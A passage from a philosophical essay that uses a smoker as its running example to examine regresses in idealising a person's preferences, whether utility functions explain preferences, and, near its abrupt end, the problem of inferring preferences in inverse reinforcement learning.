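The difficulty is then to tell insight from manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. They could see this change as brainwashing or as coming to a more compelling vision of life, and after reading the novel they would take the second view. One possible test for manipulation is whether the method of persuasion would work for any conclusion, as hypnosis might. But people would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few would disown their attachment for that reason. The novel also might not count as manipulation under this test, because it works only for egoism.

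If we try to choose a procedure without consulting the person's own attitudes, the most natural candidate is to give them full information. This would correct simple mistakes, like that of the man in Yudkowsky's example who asks for the wrong box. But knowing every fact about smoking would not tell a smoker how much an evening's pleasure is worth compared with a month of life. Holding all the facts would also take a mind far larger than any human's. Few people would decide what to do for a dog by asking what it would want if it had such a mind, and Carlsmith doubts that such a being's opinions would have much authority over the person it came from.

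More detailed procedures require more judgements of value. Reflective equilibrium, for instance, leaves open how much weight to give simple principles against intuitions about cases. Scientists can learn how much weight to give simplicity by seeing which theories turn out to be accurate. But on this view of value, a principle has nothing to be accurate about until the procedure has finished.

The smoker could instead use the procedure that she herself favours. Carlsmith raises three problems with this:

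- She may be torn about procedures as well as about cigarettes. Telling her to resolve this by the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule.
- Her opinions about procedures are only some of her attitudes, and it isn't clear why they should overrule the rest. This is Watson's objection again.
- She could no longer be wrong about procedures. Suppose she favours solitary reflection but discovers that it would lead her to give up her friends. She might take this as a reason to distrust solitary reflection, and the rule would not let her.

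The remaining option is the procedure she would favour if she were idealised, but she can't know who that idealised person is until she has chosen a procedure. It isn't enough that a procedure would lead her to endorse it, because a bad procedure could do the same. A hypnotist hired by a tobacco company could convince her both that smoking is the best thing in life and that hypnosis had helped her see this. Adding supervisors doesn't end the search either. If ten copies of her checked every step for a thousand years, she could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why nobody was checking the copies' work.

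### Why look beyond actual desires

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic doubt. If a person's desires determine what is good for her, he asked, why not use the desires she already has? Sobel (2009) summarises the argument in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. People charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no reason to charge it. Similarly, improving the smoker's thinking makes sense if it helps her discover what is good for her, but not if things are good for her because she thinks they are.

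Enoch considered other reasons to idealise. One is that a theory based on informed desires may match people's judgements about particular cases better, but he thought this was not enough to support it, since many theories could match them. Another is that people try to imagine their options more fully when unsure what would be good for them. Enoch thought they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to find. He conceded that his argument has much less force against philosophers who openly want to revise this ordinary idea of value.

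Sobel answers that idealisation has a simpler purpose, to give people an accurate understanding of their options. A careful experimenter who wanted to find out which ice cream someone likes best would vary the order of the flavours and have the person clear their palate between them. The experimenter could do this without knowing the answer in advance or believing that one flavour is best whatever the person likes. Sobel also points out that someone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose outcome is so hard to predict.

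This is a good reply for desires that rest on false expectations. If the smoker fears that life without cigarettes would be one long craving, talking to people who quit years ago could correct her. The reply doesn't help if she is still conflicted once she knows what both lives would be like. Sobel defends idealisation only in accounts of well-being, and Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

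### When the order of arguments matters

The ice cream experimenter varies the order because one flavour can affect the taste of the next. Arguments can do this too. Suppose the smoker will hear two:

- The friendship argument is that she has had her best conversations over cigarettes, and that people who worry about their health miss what makes life worth prolonging. It is worth 3 points for smoking, and once she accepts it, she gives later arguments about health half their usual weight.
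- The health argument is that cigarettes may well kill her early, and that nicotine makes people invent excuses. It is worth 4 points for quitting, and once she accepts it, she gives later arguments for smoking half their usual weight.

If she starts out undecided, the order determines what she concludes:

| Heard first | Effect of first argument | Effect of second argument | Total in favour of quitting |
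|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | −3 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | −1 |
| Health | 4 | −3 × 0.5 = −1.5 | 2.5 |

She hears the same arguments in either order, so the difference isn't due to missing information. She can't stop the first argument from affecting how she hears the second, and she might not want to, because that effect may be something she has learned.

In a forum discussion about extrapolating human values, one writer argued that this kind of path dependence undermines the idea that a person has true values. The writer reasoned that reward and punishment continually rearrange the connections in the brain, so a person is not carrying out one fixed computation whose answer others could work out in advance. Another writer agreed that people's values are heavily path-dependent and that extrapolation probably has no unique result, but rejected the assumption that a utility function has to stay the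 same over time. This writer proposed thinking of people as having learned utility functions that respond to their surroundings.

The second writer is right that path dependence doesn't rule out a utility function. Let Uₜ be the smoker's utility function after t arguments, Hₜ the list of arguments she has accepted so far, and aₜ₊₁ the next argument. A rule F can then describe how she changes:

Uₜ₊₁ = F(Uₜ, Hₜ, aₜ₊₁).

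But F gives different results for the two orders, and neither counts as a mistake under F. Suppose her doctor has to decide which argument to raise first. The doctor could choose the order whose result she would now prefer, which gives her present values authority over her later ones. Or the doctor could choose the order that would leave her most satisfied by the standards she ends up with, which might mean talking her into wanting whatever is easiest to get. The changeable function describes her at every step, but it doesn't supply the single set of true values whose existence the first writer doubted.

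### Values a person does not have yet

Philosophers who explain self-governance by self-approval have trouble explaining how people come to care about something new. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of a 2018 book, Callard argues that a person can endorse only what she already values. Suppose the smoker values only cigarettes, her daughter and her independence. If she asks whether cigarettes are valuable, she relies on the value she is trying to assess. She could ask whether someone who valued only a daughter and independence should value cigarettes too. But if the answer is no, little follows for her, because she isn't that person.

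She could also ask whether her love of cigarettes fits with her other values, and conclude that it doesn't. Callard points out that this changes only her opinion of what she ought to value, and she would still love cigarettes. To change that, she would have to work on herself, as people do when they join a gym hoping to come to like exercise.

Callard adapts a paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she has only worked out what those values imply, but if it doesn't follow from them, she didn't bring about the change herself. A similar problem arises for idealisation procedures. If a procedure only works out what the smoker's present values imply, there is a clear reason to treat the result as representing her, but the procedure can't give her a value that is new in Callard's sense. If it does give her new values, there must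 be some other reason to treat the result as representing her.

Callard's solution is to give authority to the later self. Someone who takes up running before she can see what runners love about it is trying to see it as the person she hopes to become would. That person's values determine whether her early efforts succeeded. Callard insists that this involves no backward causation, since the smoker's present desires can cause her to change in the ordinary way.

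This is a convincing description of how people learn to love music or running. But if different paths lead to different later selves, the smoker still has to choose which self to learn from. At 70 she could be a contented smoker or a keen runner, and either could judge her present efforts with equal confidence. Her current utility function can assign a number to becoming a runner, but that number reflects what she now expects of running, not what she would find in it.

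### Ways of ending the regress

If all the procedures led to the same preferences, the choice between them would hardly matter, and the regress would be, in Mongin's terms, harmless. Carlsmith treats this convergence as possible but gives no strong reason to expect it. Partial agreement is more likely. For example, almost no plausible procedure would leave the smoker wanting to eat as many bricks as possible, so she can reject that goal without deciding which procedure is best.

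Participants in the forum discussion also defended partial agreement. One cited an earlier proposal in which a thousand copies of a thoughtful person live together and discuss the future until a large majority agrees on a plan. Slightly different versions of the group might choose different plans, but the proposal's author would consider any of those plans, picked at random, a good outcome. Another suspected that moderate improvements in someone's thinking would all lead in roughly the same direction, even if unlimited improvement led to no single answer.

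These are reasonable guesses, but they depend on which procedures count as plausible. If the hypnotist's method counted, the results would diverge. Somebody has to exclude it, and the utility function can't if its numbers are supposed to come from the procedures that remain. One of Carlsmith's readers also questioned the argument that people should bet on convergence because they have nothing to lose if it fails. That may be true of someone with few settled values, but a person with firm convictions could give up something she cares about for the fairly arbitrary result of a procedure.

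Another way to end the regress is to look for a reflective fixed point, a set of views that would survive further reflection by its own standards. In the two-argument example, the smoker could go back at the end and reconsider both arguments together. Let f and h be the weights she finally gives to the friendship and health arguments, where 1 is full weight. Each argument reduces the weight of the other by half at most, in proportion to its own weight:

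f = 1 − 0.5h and h = 1 − 0.5f.

The only solution is f = h = 2/3. The total in favour of quitting is then 2/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 3 = 2/3 whichever argument she heard first, so reconsidering has removed the effect of the order.

It works here because neither argument is a reason to dismiss the other completely. If each were a reason to ignore the other, the equations would be f = 1 − h and h = 1 − f, which are the same equation. Any two weights that add up to 1 would satisfy it, and the total could be anywhere from −3 to 4. A committed smoker and a committed non-smoker would each have a stable view, with a reason to ignore the opposing argument. So whether there is one fixed point or many depends on the rule for reconsidering, and that rule comes from outside the utility function.

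One of Carlsmith's readers preferred small steps. A person makes a modest improvement that she already trusts, such as removing an urgent danger, and lets her improved self choose the next one. This protects her from the hypnotist better than accepting any procedure that she would endorse after going through it. The reader acknowledged that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, and that hard choices would remain after the obvious improvements.

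Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2020 to do without a final authority, using language learning as a model. No speaker or rulebook is the final authority on correct English, yet children learn to speak it from people who make mistakes. Demski wants AI systems to learn human norms in a similar way, treating all feedback as uncertain, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback. Because there is no limit to the number of levels of feedback, the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

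Suppose the smoker says that quitting would be better for her. A listener who had no opinion beforehand and considers such statements 80% reliable gives an 80% probability to her being right. She adds that she has just quarrelled with her daughter, and that what she says after quarrels is only 60% reliable. If the listener fully accepts this, the probability falls to 60%. She then says that she tends to be too hard on herself about quarrels, so the listener gives her second statement only half its weight, and the probability rises to 70%. If another remark halves the weight of that correction, the probability falls to 65%. If each further remark halved the weight of the one before it, the probability would settle at about 67%, even though every remark was open to doubt.

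In the example, the regress ends because each correction is half the size of the one before. If every correction were as large as the last, the probability would swing between 80% and 60% forever. The outcome therefore depends largely on assumptions about how much each level should affect the others, and the smoker's utility function doesn't contain them. The percentages also make sense only if she can be right or wrong about what is better for her. Enoch would ask what makes her right. Demski's comparison with language suggests that a norm can exist without an independent authority, but English speakers agree on most sentences, while the smoker's reflections about cigarettes may conflict.

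Carlsmith's preferred answer is that the person must ultimately choose. She can imagine many idealised versions of herself and treat them as advisers, trusting some more than others, but none has authority over her unless she grants it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith responded that the friend would be free to reject that self, however ideal the procedure that produced it had seemed.

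Carlsmith supports this with an example. Suppose the smoker believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she receives it. Her belief then implies only that she should do whatever she would do now, which doesn't help her choose. She has to decide without looking to another version of herself.

This ends the regress, but it resembles the decisive commitment that Watson called arbitrary. Carlsmith expects such choices to differ from picking at random between two identical tins of soup, because people care about the result, but admits to not having worked out the difference. A reader added that nobody chooses advisers from a neutral position, because the self that chooses is also a product of its history. If the smoker decides to trust the month by the sea, a utility function can record the values she adopts. Before she decides, it could include her present leanings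 and a forecast of her choice, but she could not learn from either which month to trust.

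## Whether the utility function explains the preferences it represents

After the smoker decides which month to trust, someone could write down a utility function that her decision maximises. They could do this whichever month she chose, even if she chose by tossing a coin. If some function fits whatever she does, then finding one that fits seems to explain nothing about why she prefers one thing to another.

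### A function for every policy

The construction behind this worry is short. Let π be any policy, and let h be a history in which an agent meets situations s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and responds with actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Each situation includes everything the agent has seen and done up to then. Define

u(h) = 1 if aₜ = π(sₜ) at every step t, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever happens, and no history has a higher utility, so π maximises expected utility. The smoker's policy might be to smoke on Mondays, refuse on Tuesdays, and do the reverse after talking to her sister. The function gives 1 to every history in which she does this, and an equally simple function would give 1 to the histories in which she does the opposite.

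Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher, used this construction to prove that every agent is equivalent to some utility maximiser. In the comments under *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Tim Tyler described a version that a programmer could build for any agent a computer can simulate. The programmer puts a model of the smoker inside a "wrapper" that inputs what she would see, records which action the model selects, assigns 1 to that action and 0 to all others, and then performs the action with the highest number. Tyler concluded that there was nothing wrong with utility-based models of people.

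Sotala replied that the model inside the wrapper would still be the interesting part, and asked for a case where wrapping it helped. Tyler answered that the benefit was generality, since putting a person and a machine in the same form lets us compare their values. Another critic likened the function to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. An observer has to know what the smoker will do before assigning the 1, so the function can't help predict it. The number also plays no part in her choice, because the wrapper finds the action by running the model before it assigns the number. Tyler responded that without the numbering step the program would not be a utility maximiser, and the proof would fail.

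Tyler is right about the proof, but the proof doesn't provide the promised comparison. A wrapped smoker assigns 1 to lighting a cigarette at a party, and a wrapped chess program assigns 1 to moving its bishop. We can't tell from these numbers whether the smoker and the program share any values.

The construction also misrepresents preferences, even though it matches everything a person would do. It assigns a utility of 1 both to a history in which the smoker follows her policy and develops lung cancer and to one in which she follows it and stays healthy. It therefore represents her as indifferent between the two, although she prefers to stay healthy. If a doctor offers her a treatment that lowers her risk, she accepts, but the function fits that choice only because accepting was part of her policy.

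A utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense can have just two values for outcomes, 0 and 1. For example, someone who cares only whether she wins a race values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so a 30% chance of winning is worth 0.3 to her. One critic therefore went too far in denying that the construction yields such a function on the grounds that it contains only those two values. But the person in the race does rank gambles by her chance of winning, whereas nobody has any reason to think that the smoker ranks them by her chance of sticking to her policy.

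### Piper's dilemma and Hodgson's complaint

In the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the philosopher Adrian Piper turned the worry into a dilemma for the claim that all human action maximises utility. If the theory puts no restriction on what people ultimately want, an economist can use it to account for any action. When the smoker burns a £20 note, for example, the economist can say that she wanted to see it burn. The theory is then universal but vacuous. If it does restrict people's ultimate ends, it has content, but some actions will not count as maximising utility, so it is no longer universal.

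In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper argues that we can't avoid the problem by treating utility maximisation as an end that everyone has in addition to their particular ends, because this is inconsistent. To rank maximising above her other ends, the smoker would have to compare what she would lose by pursuing each end, which assumes that she could give up maximising if she would lose too much by it. But if everyone maximises all the time, she can't give it up. So maximising both does and doesn't have a place in her ranking. The inconsistency disappears if maximising is only something that some people sometimes value.

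This argument works against economists who think that people aim to maximise utility, but many economists don't think that. A representation theorem requires only that the smoker's choices fit a pattern, whatever she is trying to do. The charge of vacuity is more serious for these economists, though Piper limits its scope. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the book that contains the chapter, allows that the model may have important applications to investments, lottery tickets and insurance.

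The economist Hodgson (2025) argues similarly in *Altruism and morality* that a theory that fits all behaviour, as utility maximisation does, reveals nothing about motives. If someone chooses an option worth $4 over one worth $5, an economist can still say she maximised her utility by supposing that she enjoys losing or likes to see other people win. Since nobody can observe utility, no experiment can show that she failed to maximise it. Hodgson doesn't regard the theory as a tautology, because people might not be maximising anything, and accepts that science needs some assumptions it can't test, such as that every event has a cause. Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing, who use and defend the theory, also wrote that it "expresses but does not explain individual preferences".

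Another defender, Gordon Tullock, suggested that economists could treat organisms from bacteria to bears as if they had the same general type of utility function as people. Hodgson replies that we can learn little about human psychology in particular from a theory that applies so widely. That would include people's opinions of their own desires, since a function that fits a bacterium has no place for such opinions.

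Hodgson also argues that the theory can't accommodate altruism that leaves the helper worse off even after counting any warm glow. This is a problem only if utility means satisfaction. Sen noted that a consistent altruist also maximises utility if the numbers just represent her ranking of the options. But we can then learn even less from them about why she helps.

### What the axioms rule out

Both critics assume that an economist can describe outcomes however they like after seeing the choice. If the economist has to fix the set of possible outcomes first, the axioms rule out many patterns of choice. A participant in another forum discussion explained that this is because the same options appear in different decisions. Transitivity, for example, links the choices between A and B, B and C, and A and C. Saying that someone has a utility function is therefore a claim about which of their choices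 can occur together, including choices in situations that never arise.

Lotteries share many more parts than simple options do. Suppose the smoker prefers gum for certain to a 30% chance of a cigarette and a 70% chance of nothing. Independence then requires her to prefer a 50% chance of gum to a 15% chance of a cigarette, because the second choice only halves her chance of getting each original option. If she chooses the 15% chance of a cigarette instead, no utility function over the three outcomes fits both choices. Many people do reverse their choices in this way when one of the original options is certain, so the axioms rule out preferences that many people have.

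The axioms exclude almost all possible patterns of choice. If the probabilities of a cigarette, gum and nothing have to be multiples of 10%, there are 66 possible lotteries and 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 pairs of them. A person choosing one lottery from each pair could do so in 2²¹⁴⁵ ways, a number with 646 digits. If she ranks a cigarette first, gum second and nothing last, and is never indifferent between two lotteries, only 32 of those patterns of choice maximise expected utility. The utility she assigns to gum determines which of the 32 is hers.

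An economist can still make both choices consistent with the theory by splitting one outcome into two. Suppose getting nothing feels worse to the smoker when she could have had gum for certain. Say a cigarette is worth 1, gum 0.25, nothing 0, and "nothing, after turning down certain gum" −0.2. In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0.16, which is less than 0.25, so she takes the gum. In the second, the gum gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the cigarette gamble 0.15, so she takes the cigarette gamble.

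It also implies that she should want a friend to take the 30% gamble on her behalf and never mention the gum, rather than hand her the gum, because she would then have nothing to regret and the gamble would be worth 0.3. If she doesn't want this, the economist could split the outcomes again. Repeated splitting eventually leads to the construction that gives 1 to a single policy, where every history is a separate outcome and no two decisions share any parts.

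So a theory can avoid Piper's dilemma, applying to every choice a person makes and still having content, if it specifies the outcomes in advance and could turn out to be wrong. But economists who accept that risk can no longer be certain that everyone maximises utility.

### Short functions and long records

A utility function can also be given content without fixing the domain in advance. In a later argument about the sharpshooter function, one participant proposed assigning simpler functions a higher probability. Someone who wanted to help the smoker would then look for the simplest function that fits her behaviour. The participant expected this function to be more informative than the sharpshooter's, because people mostly do things for comprehensible purposes. When a critic asked for a proof, the participant answered that this was an observation about people, not a theorem, since no simpler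 function would fit a person who behaved randomly.

Suppose an economist records whether the smoker accepts a cigarette on each of 200 evenings. A plain list of her choices takes 200 bits. Suppose a function of price, company and tiredness takes 40 bits to write down and correctly predicts her choice on 190 evenings. Specifying the number of exceptions and their dates takes another 62 bits, for a total of 102, about half the length of the list. Hardly any random sequences of 200 choices could be shortened this much, so the function captures some real regularity in her behaviour. The wrapper can't shorten the description, because it contains a complete model of her and adds a numbering step.

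Byrnes makes a related argument that calling an AI system a utility maximiser has no implications until somebody adds constraints, since anything can go into a utility function. The other participant in that discussion still found the description useful when combined with the assumptions that simpler functions are more likely and that the function depends on what happens in the agent's environment. If "environment" means the world outside the agent, the second assumption excludes the sharpshooter's function, because that function depends on whether the agent's actions match its policy.

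A short function may still fit for the wrong reason. Suppose the smoker accepts cigarettes mainly on Fridays, when an old friend visits. A short function that gives extra value to Friday cigarettes would be accurate until the friend started coming on Tuesdays. The fit of a short function is therefore good evidence that there is something to explain, but weaker evidence that the function explains it correctly.

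### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

People's preferences also change, and an economist who can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in taste can explain away every failed forecast. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, rejected this approach and proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. Economists would then have to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, both broadly defined.

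This requires a different domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an ambiguity in saying that someone prefers coffee to tea, because a merchant may prefer to stock one and drink the other. What matters is what people can do with the goods. Stigler and Becker accordingly define utility over what they call commodities, such as the appreciation of music, which people produce for themselves from things they buy, their time and their skill. For music,

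M = M(t, S),

where M is the appreciation produced, t is the time spent listening, and S is the skill that past listening has built up. Stigler and Becker call this skill consumption capital. As it grows, each hour yields more appreciation, which lowers the cost of a unit of appreciation. People may then listen more than they used to with exactly the same utility function.

With harmful addictions, experience reduces the capital. Suppose cigarettes cost the smoker 50p each and she smokes for relief. At first each one gives her 2 units of relief, but years of smoking reduce this to 1. Suppose also that she cuts her consumption of relief by a quarter whenever its cost doubles. Leaving aside any concern she has about her future tolerance, she would behave as follows:

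| | Relief per cigarette | Cost per unit of relief | Units of relief per day | Cigarettes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 25p | 20 | 10 |
| Years later | 1 | 50p | 15 | 15 |
| After a tax doubles the price | 1 | £1 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the model, the smoker's tastes stay the same, even though she smokes more over the years while getting less out of it, as if her taste for cigarettes were growing. Her smoking grows because relief takes more cigarettes to get, and she doesn't cut back much on relief in response. For the same reason, doubling the price of cigarettes reduces her smoking by only 25%.

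Music works the other way. Suppose doubling a listener's skill halves the cost of appreciation, and she responds by consuming four times as much appreciation. Her listening time only doubles, because each hour now yields twice as much. If the cost of an hour's listening then doubled, she would cut her listening to a quarter. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that a rise in price will affect people with beneficial addictions more than people with harmful ones. For example, a tax on concerts would reduce attendance more than a similar tax on cigarettes would reduce smoking among addicts, who would mostly keep smoking and pay the tax.

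This prediction has some explanatory value because it connects two different changes. An economist could estimate from the growth of the smoker's habit how strongly she responds to the cost of relief, then use the result to forecast the effect of a tax. Stigler and Becker hold that insensitivity to price leads to addiction, while the usual view is that addiction makes people insensitive to price. Both views predict a weak response to taxes. But Stigler and Becker's theory would be hard to defend if people who were very sensitive to the cost of relief before they smoked became heavy smokers just as often as anyone else.

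Stigler and Becker also apply the theory to not deliberating. Searching for a good price takes effort, so a shopper may do better to return to the same shop for a while. They calculate that the best number of purchases between searches is roughly

r = √(2C / δp),

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price of the good, and δ is the rate at which the price the shopper pays rises after each search. If a search costs the smoker £1.80 of her time, a pack costs £10 and δ is 1%, then r = √(3.6 / 0.1) = 6. If packs cost £40, she should search after every three. So habit, which seems to conflict with maximising utility, becomes an efficient way to do it.

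The habit argument also shows how economists can protect the theory from evidence. Stigler and Becker accept that stable behaviour might contradict their approach when prices and incomes change. But they explain why behaviour would be stable if the changes are temporary: people have built up knowledge and skills that suit the old conditions, and replacing them isn't worthwhile. If the smoker ignores a price rise, an economist can say that she took it to be temporary. This explanation is legitimate only if there is some way to find out what she expected other than observing that she kept smoking.

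Critics have made the same complaint about consumption capital. An opinion article in Mises Daily accuses Stigler and Becker of eliminating changes of taste only by renaming them. Hodgson objects that Becker's predictions all depend on assumptions beyond utility maximisation. He is right, but most scientific theories need additional assumptions to predict anything. It matters more whether economists can check those assumptions separately. They could measure the smoker's tolerance by how much relief a fixed dose of nicotine gives her. If a month without cigarettes restored her original tolerance, the model above predicts that she would return to 10 a day, so economists would need another explanation if she went straight back to 15.

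Evidence about music is harder to interpret. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on cultural economics, cites Italian survey data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while others listen selectively to popular music. This could be because experience builds skill, or because people with broad tastes take up an instrument. The chapter also mentions a rival theory in which people learn by consuming.

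Stigler and Becker's claim is also stronger than the claim that people have utility functions. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, distinguishes three ways to explain a change of preference. The first allows only a person's information to change, the second also lets her prior beliefs change, and the third lets her fundamental desires change too. A smoker who wants to quit after seeing a worrying lung scan fits the first. If she comes to think that her doctor exaggerates less than she had supposed, the second may be enough. If she begins to care about being alive at 80, the third describes her most naturally, and someone who insists that tastes are fixed has to find an older desire that this one serves. An economist can always suppose that she had one, but as with the regret example, this explains something only if the older desire has consequences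 elsewhere in her life.

### A centre of mass without a body

None of these replies addresses deliberation directly. In a discussion about estimating people's utility functions after different amounts of reflection, one commenter worried that such functions leave out the mechanism that produces preferences. The commenter argued that describing a change in a person's preferences as a change in her utility function is like saying that a centre of mass moved without mentioning the body.

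The writer who had proposed the estimates accepted the description but was less troubled by it. The writer thought utility functions were still more precise than people's intuitive guesses about what is good for others, and that a decision-maker who knows the functions leave something out can allow for extra uncertainty. This answers a practical worry about guidance, but it doesn't make the functions better at explaining change.

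The comparison is, if anything, too kind to utility functions. Physicists can ignore most of a diver's body when they calculate the path of her centre of mass, because the forces between its parts cancel out. If M is her mass, a is the acceleration of her centre of mass, and F is the total force on her from outside, then

F = Ma,

whether she tucks in her knees or waves her arms. Nobody has found a similar law for preferences. The smoker's conclusion can depend on which of two arguments she hears first, so an observer who knows her present utility function and everything that anyone will say to her may still need to know how she thinks.

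An object's mass and centre of mass don't fully determine how it moves. A stick and a ball that match in both will turn differently if someone pushes them off-centre. Similarly, two smokers may have the same utility function tonight, with gum at 0.4, one because of withdrawal and the other after a month of reflection. After a fortnight on nicotine patches, the first may value cigarettes much less, while the second may not have changed.

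The relocation objection thus applies to a function that gives the smoker's position at each moment and lists the moments when it changed. Adding her thoughts to the domain makes the list longer and more detailed. The function starts to explain her preferences when it includes something like a law of motion, which would have to describe how one thought changes her response to the next.

### Choosing what to represent

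Anyone writing such a law must first choose a domain, and that choice may already contain some of what they wanted to explain. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself which of the two to have, and she ends up with different meals than if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy.

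Masha's question is part of her state space, the division of situations and actions into units coarse enough to plan with. Aronowitz uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take in each state. The rewards arrive at particular times and don't determine how the agent divides up the world, so two agents who get the same rewards can behave differently.

Suppose a cigarette with friends is worth 5 to a smoker, a cigarette alone is worth 1, and the next morning's cough subtracts 3 either way. She sees friends on 60% of evenings. If she doesn't distinguish evenings with friends from evenings alone, smoking is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 − 3 = 0.4 on average, so she smokes every night. If she starts to distinguish them, she smokes only with friends and averages 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2. Her rewards haven't changed, but an economist who saw only when she smoked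 would conclude that she had changed her mind about smoking alone.

One could reply that the state space is just a tool. The distinction improves her evenings by 0.8 on average, so she should draw it if keeping track of company takes less effort than that. Aronowitz agrees that this can be true of artificial agents. A designer who wants one robot to trim the hedges of a maze and another to find the way out can work out that the first must represent the height of the hedges and the second needs only a floor plan. The state spaces then reflect the robots' goals and add nothing to them.

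Aronowitz argues that human state spaces have other sources. In one study, people watched a video and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, as their languages would suggest. Masha's categories come from values she has given up. People keep old categories because revising all of them after every change of mind would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz concludes that state spaces are part of what people value, and that Masha is really ambivalent about her former way of life.

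The evidence supports the first step better than the last. The experiment concerned how people perceive motion, and Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested whether people's present categories reflect their past values. Masha might ask about meat and dairy only out of habit. If she could switch to asking about spice for a month without missing the old distinction, it would be odd to insist that she still valued it. If she kept returning to it or felt uneasy without it, Aronowitz's description would be more convincing.

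Even the weaker conclusion matters for utility functions. The axioms constrain choices only on a fixed domain, and Aronowitz cites Johanna Thoma's observation that economists who infer preferences from choices must assume which options people think they have. If the smoker deliberates by noticing a distinction she had missed, such as the one between smoking with friends and smoking alone, a function over "smoke" and "don't smoke" can't represent her deliberation. A function that includes the finer outcomes can represent the result, but only because the economist has drawn the distinction for her. Aronowitz doesn't extend the argument to ideal agents, who could consider every possibility in full detail. On Jeffrey's theory, the value of an option to such an agent doesn't depend on how anyone divides it.

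### A test for explanation

In one dispute about the sharpshooter function, a participant refused to call every agent a utility maximiser, arguing that the term should describe a causal structure. A real maximiser would respond in a particular way if only the probabilities attached to two options changed, and an experiment could check whether it did. The same test applies to changes of preference. An encoding of someone's deliberation explains her preferences to the extent that it predicts how they would change under interventions other than those used to build it.

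Suppose the smoker has a cigarette at six every evening, and later a friend offers her either another cigarette or some gum, at a different hour each time. For 60 evenings she takes the gum before nine and the cigarette after nine. Two functions fit this record perfectly. In both, gum is worth 0.5 and a cigarette is worth 0.2 plus 0.1 for each hour, but one counts the hours since six o'clock and the other counts the hours since she last had nicotine. They are equally short. Now suppose she puts on a patch at six that supplies nicotine all evening, and her friend makes the offer at eleven:

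| | Value of a cigarette | Value of gum | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours since six o'clock | 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.5 | Cigarette |
| Hours since last nicotine | 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 | Gum |

If she takes the gum, the second function has explained something that the first only recorded. We can't test the sharpshooter function this way, because nobody could write it down for the evening with the patch until she had chosen.

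The test shows little unless the economist fixes the outcomes, the numbers and the rule for changing them before the intervention. An encoding can also pass for one kind of intervention and fail for another. A function over acts and preferences, like the one that represented Jeffrey's smoker, can predict how much she would pay for a pill that changed what she wanted, but not how a conversation with her sister would affect her. A rule for how arguments change her mind would do better if an economist fitted it to her conclusions after hearing arguments about friendship and health, and it then correctly predicted the effect of an argument about money.

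An encoding can pass even if the utility function contributes nothing to the prediction. Suppose a psychologist uses a good theory of the smoker's deliberation to predict that a week with her sister will turn her against cigarettes. An economist then lowers the utility of cigarettes for the following week. The prediction is correct, but the psychologist's theory would have produced it without the utility function, so the relocation objection succeeds here. The objection fails against Stigler and Becker's smoker if the tax has the predicted effect, because that prediction depended on how much relief she was willing to give up as its cost rose, which her utility function determines.

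Self-evaluation could pass the stricter test too. Suppose we estimate, from what the smoker would pay to be rid of her craving, that "being someone who gives in" counts 4 points against a cigarette when it has her full attention. Suppose also that it usually has 10% of her attention. If half an hour spent considering what sort of person she wants to be raised this to 30%, without reducing her attention to anything else relevant to the choice, the cigarette should lose 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. Smokers who had preferred a cigarette to gum by 0.5 points should then switch to gum, and those who had preferred it by 1.5 should not. If the two groups switched equally often, the 4 would describe what they were willing to pay but would not explain how reflection changed their minds.

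## What an AI can learn from a person who is still deliberating

An AI assistant that works for the smoker can't observe her preferences directly. It has to work out what would help her by watching her buy cigarettes, turn them down, complain about them and change her mind. This is an example of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a utility function over single steps, and it assigns a number to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people act on their preferences well, apart from random mistakes. Someone who is still deliberating breaks this assumption, because her mistakes may follow a pattern and her preferences may not be settled.

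### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the proof behind Armstrong's claim that behaviour can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π, her actual policy. They assume the observer already knows π and can predict everything she will ever do, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

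Suppose the smoker refuses cigarettes at breakfast and accepts them in the evening. At least five explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What an assistant would do if it believed this |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Pursues it at breakfast, works against it in the evening | Hide the pack in the evening |
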